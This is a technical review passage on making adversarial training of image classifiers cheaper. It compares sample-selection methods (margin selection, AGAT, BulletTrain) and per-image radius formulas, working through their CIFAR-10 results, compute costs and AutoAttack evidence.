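Asante, Tetteh and colleagues (2026), in *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection*, tested margin selection again while developing their own method, AGAT. AGAT makes a randomly altered copy x̃ of each image, for example by flipping it, shifting it or erasing part of it, and measures how much the logits f change:

s = ‖f(x) − f(x̃)‖ / (‖x − x̃‖ + η)

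Here η is another small constant. The program then attacks the images with the highest scores. These are the CIFAR-10 results from both papers:

| Images attacked | Clean, Ye | PGD-40, Ye | Clean, Asante | PGD-50, Asante |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 78.73% | 38.02% | 73.87% | 36.09% |
| Random choice | 71.28% | 30.23% | 71.44% | 31.95% |
| Margin selection | 79.32% | 40.25% | 73.56% | 31.92% |
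| Gradient matching | 73.48% | 32.19% | – | – |
| AGAT | – | – | 74.40% | 38.49% |

(Ye and colleagues attacked 25% of each batch. The results of Asante and colleagues are for 20%, averaged over three runs.)

Ye and colleagues found that margin selection produced a model ten points more robust than random choice did, and even slightly more robust than attacking every image. In the later test, margin selection was no better than random choice. Asante and colleagues found it better than random choice on CIFAR-100 but worse on Tiny ImageNet, so its benefit seems to depend on the data and the training setup.

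Both papers compare their methods with undertrained baseline networks, which are much easier to match than good ones. The ResNet-18 that Fakorede and colleagues trained with ordinary PGD kept 47.95% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. That is about ten points more than either fully attacked network in the table achieved against PGD, a weaker attack. The PGD-40 test of Ye and colleagues is also odd, because their network without any adversarial training kept 11.55% accuracy. Such networks normally fall to zero, as the one trained by Asante and colleagues did.

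### Does a small logit margin mean a nearby boundary?

An image's distance from the decision boundary depends on both its logit margin and how steeply that margin falls as the image changes. Margin selection treats any image with a small margin as close to the boundary. Suppose one image has a margin of 2 that falls by 40 per unit of perturbation, and another has a margin of 4 that falls by 200. The first reaches the boundary at a perturbation of 0.05 and the second at 0.02. With a radius of 8/255, or about 0.031, only the second can be pushed across, but margin selection gives the first twice the weight.

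Asante and colleagues prove that this mismatch can be arbitrarily large. They construct a two-class network whose logit margin is A at the original image and falls at a rate n in one direction. A and n can take any positive values, so a boundary can be very close to the image however confident the network is. They do not show that training produces such networks.

Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, tested the assumption on finished networks. For 32 adversarially trained networks, they estimated the distance to the boundary for all 10,000 test images with FAB, the attack in AutoAttack that looks for the smallest successful perturbation. They then used Kendall's rank correlation to compare the ranking by distance with the ranking by logit margin. A correlation of 0.75 means the two rankings agree on the order of seven out of eight pairs of images.

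For 30 of the networks, the correlation was between 0.68 and 0.85, so the logit margin is usually a good guide. The two exceptions were an MMA network, at 0.28, and a network trained with another method that tries to enlarge margins directly, at 0.43. A correlation of 0.28 means that the rankings agree on only 64% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Two networks are too few to establish a pattern, but they suggest that the logit margin may be least reliable after training that concentrates on the boundary.

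Suppose a program sets a cut-off on the logit margin to catch 95% of the images with a boundary within 8/255. The cut-off also catches 23% of the robust images for a PGD-trained ResNet-18 and 83% for the MMA network, so with the MMA network the program would still attack nearly every image.

Ngnawé and colleagues improved the ranking by training a small network to predict an image's distance to the decision boundary, using the classifier's internal features as input. They needed measured distances for only 5,000 images, and the correlation for the MMA network rose from 0.28 to 0.57. During adversarial training, though, this predictor would need regular retraining, like the policy of Nie and colleagues.

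Even with a perfect ranking, searching only a quarter of the images would miss some that are open to attack. The PGD-trained ResNet-18 classified 82% of the test images correctly but only 37% under AutoAttack, so 45% were classified correctly until they were attacked. That share may be lower on training images, which the network has already seen.

AGAT is meant to measure steepness instead. Asante and colleagues prove that its score can't exceed the steepest change in the logits near the image, provided the altered copy lies within the attack radius. Flipping or shifting a photograph changes many pixels by far more than the radius of 8/255, so the proof doesn't cover the alterations they use. The score may still be useful for picking images, but it measures the model's response to large, ordinary changes rather than small adversarial ones.

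### Fewer steps instead of none

An earlier method avoids the choice between a full attack and none. Hua, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *BulletTrain*, divide each batch into three groups:

- misclassified images, which get no attack
- boundary images, which the network classifies correctly but an attack can flip, and which get ten PGD steps
- robust images, which stay correct under attack and get up to two steps

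To test this idea, they first ran full attacks on MNIST to sort the images reliably, then left out one group at a time. With seven steps on every image, robust accuracy was 90.6%. Without attacks on boundary images, accuracy stayed below 40%, however many steps they used on the other groups. Leaving out the misclassified images raised the best result by about one percentage point, and leaving out the robust ones lowered it to 89.2%.

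In actual training, the program has to predict each image's group before the attack. It uses the variance of the class probabilities, which is high when the network gives one class most of the probability. Among the correctly classified images, it treats those with the lowest variance as boundary images. To decide how many, it estimates the share of robust images by multiplying a running average of robust accuracy over recent batches by a safety factor of about 0.8.

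Hua and colleagues applied this to TRADES training of a large network on CIFAR-10:

| Attack during training | Clean | PGD-20 | Measured speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten steps on every image | 84.92% | 56.61% | 1 |
| Four steps on every image | 84.23% | 53.95% | 2.2 |
| Two steps on every image | 85.43% | 50.56% | 3.0 |
| BulletTrain: 10 boundary, 2 robust | 85.89% | 56.35% | 2.2 |
| BulletTrain: 3 boundary, 2 robust | 86.66% | 55.93% | 3.0 |
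| BulletTrain: 10 boundary, 0 robust | 87.50% | 52.10% | 2.7 |

At the same speed, BulletTrain was 2.4 to 5.4 points more robust than training with a shorter attack on every image. Removing the two steps on robust images lowered robustness by more than four points and saved little time. These images seem to need a large perturbation but not a precise one, and the program makes each of the two steps 85% of the radius so that the attack can still reach the full radius.

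Friendly adversarial training does the opposite and spends most of its steps on the robust images.

### When attacking fewer images is worthwhile

Suppose a program attacks 40% of each batch with PGD-10. The attack then takes 0.4 × 30 = 12 units per image on average instead of 30. The weight update adds 3 units, bringing the total to 15, compared with 33 for attacking every image.

Choosing the images may take one more forward pass, which raises the total to 16. A method that also trains on the unaltered images can reuse that pass. If it trains on unaltered versions of only the unselected images, it can't reuse the pass for the selected ones, but these are at most 40% of the images, so the pass adds at most 0.4 units instead of 1.

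The program could instead use the same 12 units to run PGD-4 on every image. The results of Hua and colleagues suggest that it is better to concentrate the steps on boundary images, provided the other correctly classified images still get an attack with few steps. BulletTrain's own attack averages a similar 11.6 units when 28% of images are boundary images and 54% are robust.

The line search of Nie and colleagues takes about 6.6 units per image, including its one gradient. PGD-10 on selected images takes less compute only if fewer than 22% of images are selected, or 19% if the selection needs its own pass. But the line search also needs protection against catastrophic overfitting. If the gradient-alignment penalty adds 8 to 20 units, PGD-10 takes less compute for any share of selected images up to 49%, and possibly up to 89%.

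Selection could also reduce the number of line searches, but the saving is smaller. Running the search on only 40% of the images saves about 4 units per image, or 3 after subtracting the selection pass. For random-start FGSM, which takes only 3 units, the saving after the selection pass is 0.8. Selection is therefore most useful when each attack requires many gradient computations.

Selecting images reduces the computation spent on attacks only if it happens before the attack. Informed Data Selection, a 2022 method that Asante and colleagues included in their tests, attacks every image and then chooses the ones with the highest loss for the weight update. This can save part of the 3 units for the update but none of the 30 for the attack. On CIFAR-10 it took 24 minutes, compared with 18.7 minutes for ordinary PGD training.

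#### Measured times

BulletTrain sped up training by a factor of 2.2, close to the predicted 2.3. The other selection methods fell well short of their predicted speed-ups. By the counting rule, attacking 20% of the images with AGAT takes about 11 units, a third of the computation of PGD-10 training, but it reduced the training time on CIFAR-10 by only 14%, to 16.1 minutes. Attacking 30% of the images instead of 20% added 0.2 minutes, although the rule predicts about 1.5.

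Most of AGAT's time must therefore go into something other than the attack's arithmetic. Preparing the altered copies could take up the time, or a small network processing only a fifth of a batch could leave much of the GPU idle. Hua and colleagues used a far larger network, WideResNet-34-10, which probably kept the GPU busy even with part of a batch.

Asante and colleagues report a larger saving on CIFAR-100, from 36.6 minutes to 16.0. But CIFAR-100 has the same number and size of training images as CIFAR-10, so PGD training should take about as long on both. It took twice as long on CIFAR-100, while AGAT's time stayed the same, which suggests that PGD training ran for more epochs there. Their time for margin selection, nearly 100 minutes on CIFAR-10, is even harder to explain, since the method needs only one forward pass to choose the images. Their implementation was probably inefficient.

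Coreset selection shrinks the training set, so the images left out require no computation during training. *The Easy Path to Robustness* (2025) selects images by difficulty, and *Efficient Semi-Supervised Adversarial Training via Latent Clustering-Based Data Reduction* (2025) uses clustering.

### How skipped images can lose robustness

If a program doesn't attack an image, it gets no information about how easily an attack would succeed. Training on the unaltered image alone tends to increase the logit margin, but it doesn't stop the slope from growing too. The boundary can then move closer each epoch while the larger margin makes the image look safer and even less likely to be selected for attack.

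Margin selection gives every image some chance of being attacked. If an image's weight is a tenth of the batch average and the program attacks a quarter of the batch, it attacks that image about once in 40 epochs. AGAT always picks the images with the highest scores, so it may never attack some images.

BulletTrain's statistics can fail to show that skipped images have become vulnerable. It estimates the share of robust images from the accuracy on the images it has just processed. If robust images get no steps, their "attacked" versions are the unaltered images, which the network already classifies correctly, so every skipped image counts as robust without being tested. The safety factor of 0.8 counteracts this but doesn't show which images are now vulnerable.

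A simple check is to run the full attack on a few skipped images chosen at random. If the program skips 60% of the images and tests one in twenty of those skipped with PGD-10, this adds 0.9 units per image. A drop in accuracy on this sample would reveal the loss of robustness early enough to change the selection.

#### What AutoAttack might reveal

None of these three papers gives AutoAttack figures, so their savings can't be compared under that attack. Ye and colleagues list it among their tests, but the other two papers report only PGD results. Hua and colleagues ran PGD with 1,000 steps and five restarts, which left 54.41% accuracy with BulletTrain and 54.49% without it. This is encouraging, but longer PGD attacks failed to expose the weakness of MMA.

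Some methods attack every image but give robust ones less weight in the training loss. They provide some evidence about skipping attacks, because skipping the attack on an image is similar to giving its adversarial loss a weight of zero. *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* justifies the lower weights by arguing that networks have too little capacity to fit every adversarial example and should use that capacity on images near the boundary. Even large networks barely reached zero error on the attacked training images within 100 epochs.

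The AutoAttack experiment of Fakorede and colleagues on WideResNet-34-10 also included two other methods that set the weights from the margin, WAT and MAIL:

| Training | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard PGD | 56.12% | 51.92% |
| WAT | 56.63% | 50.01% |
| MAIL | 60.49% | 47.11% |
| Geometry-aware reweighting | 60.76% | 42.29% |

All three beat standard training under PGD-20 but do worse than it under AutoAttack, where the methods with the best PGD results do worst. Selective training may not share this weakness, particularly if the skipped images still get an attack that needs little computation. Given these results, though, matching full training only under PGD does not establish that a selection method saves computation without losing robustness.

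### Setting the radius with a formula

Fakorede and colleagues calculate each image's radius instead of searching for it. They propose two formulas. The margin rule, given earlier, multiplies 8/255 by e^(α · gap). The standard-deviation rule replaces the confidence gap with a modified standard deviation D of the class probabilities:

D = √( (1/C) · Σₖ (p(k) − p(y))² )

C is the number of classes, p(k) the probability of class k and p(y) that of the correct class. For CIFAR-10, α is 0.62 in this rule, compared with 0.58 in the margin rule. These are the resulting radii in brightness levels:

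| Prediction on the unaltered image | Margin rule | Standard-deviation rule |
|---|---|---|
| Certain and correct | 14.3 | 14.4 |
| Correct class and one rival at 50% each | 8.0 | 10.6 |
| All ten classes at 10% | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Certain and wrong | 4.5 | 9.7 |

Fakorede and colleagues want vulnerable images to get smaller radii. The standard-deviation rule doesn't quite do this, because it gives a confidently misclassified image a larger radius than one the network is completely unsure about.

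They justify the formulas by arguing that a small perturbation raises the loss by about ε times the length of the gradient. They assume that images with a low loss have short gradients, so these images need a larger radius for the same rise. ATAS gives images with short gradients longer steps for a similar reason. But the assumption fails for a confident prediction with a steep slope, a case where margin selection also goes wrong.

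#### Results and the effect of the warm-up

Both rules improved AutoAttack accuracy on all three datasets, here with ResNet-18:

| Data | Standard PGD | Margin rule | Standard-deviation rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 47.95% | 49.96% | 50.01% |
| SVHN | 45.94% | 49.73% | 48.58% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 17.91% | 19.75% | 20.45% |

The rules treat misclassified images very differently but give similar results, so the gain probably comes from the larger radii on confident images.

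Training warms up with a radius of 4/255 for the first 80 of 110 epochs and only then applies the formula. Fakorede and colleagues say that their method improves robustness without reducing clean accuracy, but the clean accuracy depends on the warm-up. On WideResNet-34-10, clean accuracy was 86.2% with standard training, 84.4% with the margin rule and no warm-up, and 86.9% with the margin rule and the warm-up.

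Their tests of different α values provide a fairer comparison. At α = 0.1, the radius stays between 7.2 and 8.8 levels, which is nearly fixed-radius training with the same warm-up. Clean accuracy was 88.9% and AutoAttack accuracy 51.7%. Raising α to 0.58 lowered clean accuracy to 86.8% and raised AutoAttack accuracy to 54.2%. The formula therefore seems to add 2.5 points of robustness and lose about two points of clean accuracy, which is a reasonable trade. At α = 1.2, PGD-20 accuracy was still rising, but AutoAttack accuracy had fallen to 53.5%.

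#### Larger perturbations for safe images

The formulas and the boundary searches differ most on vulnerable images. If an image's boundary is 2 levels away and its confidence gap is 0.3, a boundary search trains on the image perturbed by about 2 levels. The margin rule, which doesn't use the boundary's location, allows 9.5 levels, far beyond the boundary. For a very confident prediction with a boundary 20 levels away, Nie and colleagues' search stops at its limit of 8 or 10 levels, while the margin rule allows 14.3.

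It also saves less computation than you might expect from such a simple method. One forward pass replaces the search, but PGD still has to find the perturbation. With ten steps, the total is about 34 units, which is less than the 46 for MMA or the 63 to 93 for IAAT's pseudocode, but slightly more than standard PGD-10 training. Fakorede and colleagues report no training times.

Selective training would skip or shorten the attack on the images that the formula perturbs most. The two can still be combined, because the formula sets the size of the perturbation and BulletTrain sets the number of steps. A program could give confident images a radius of 14 levels but only two steps. With BulletTrain's shares, the attack would still take about 12 units per image, but two coarse steps may find much weaker adversarial examples at the larger radius.
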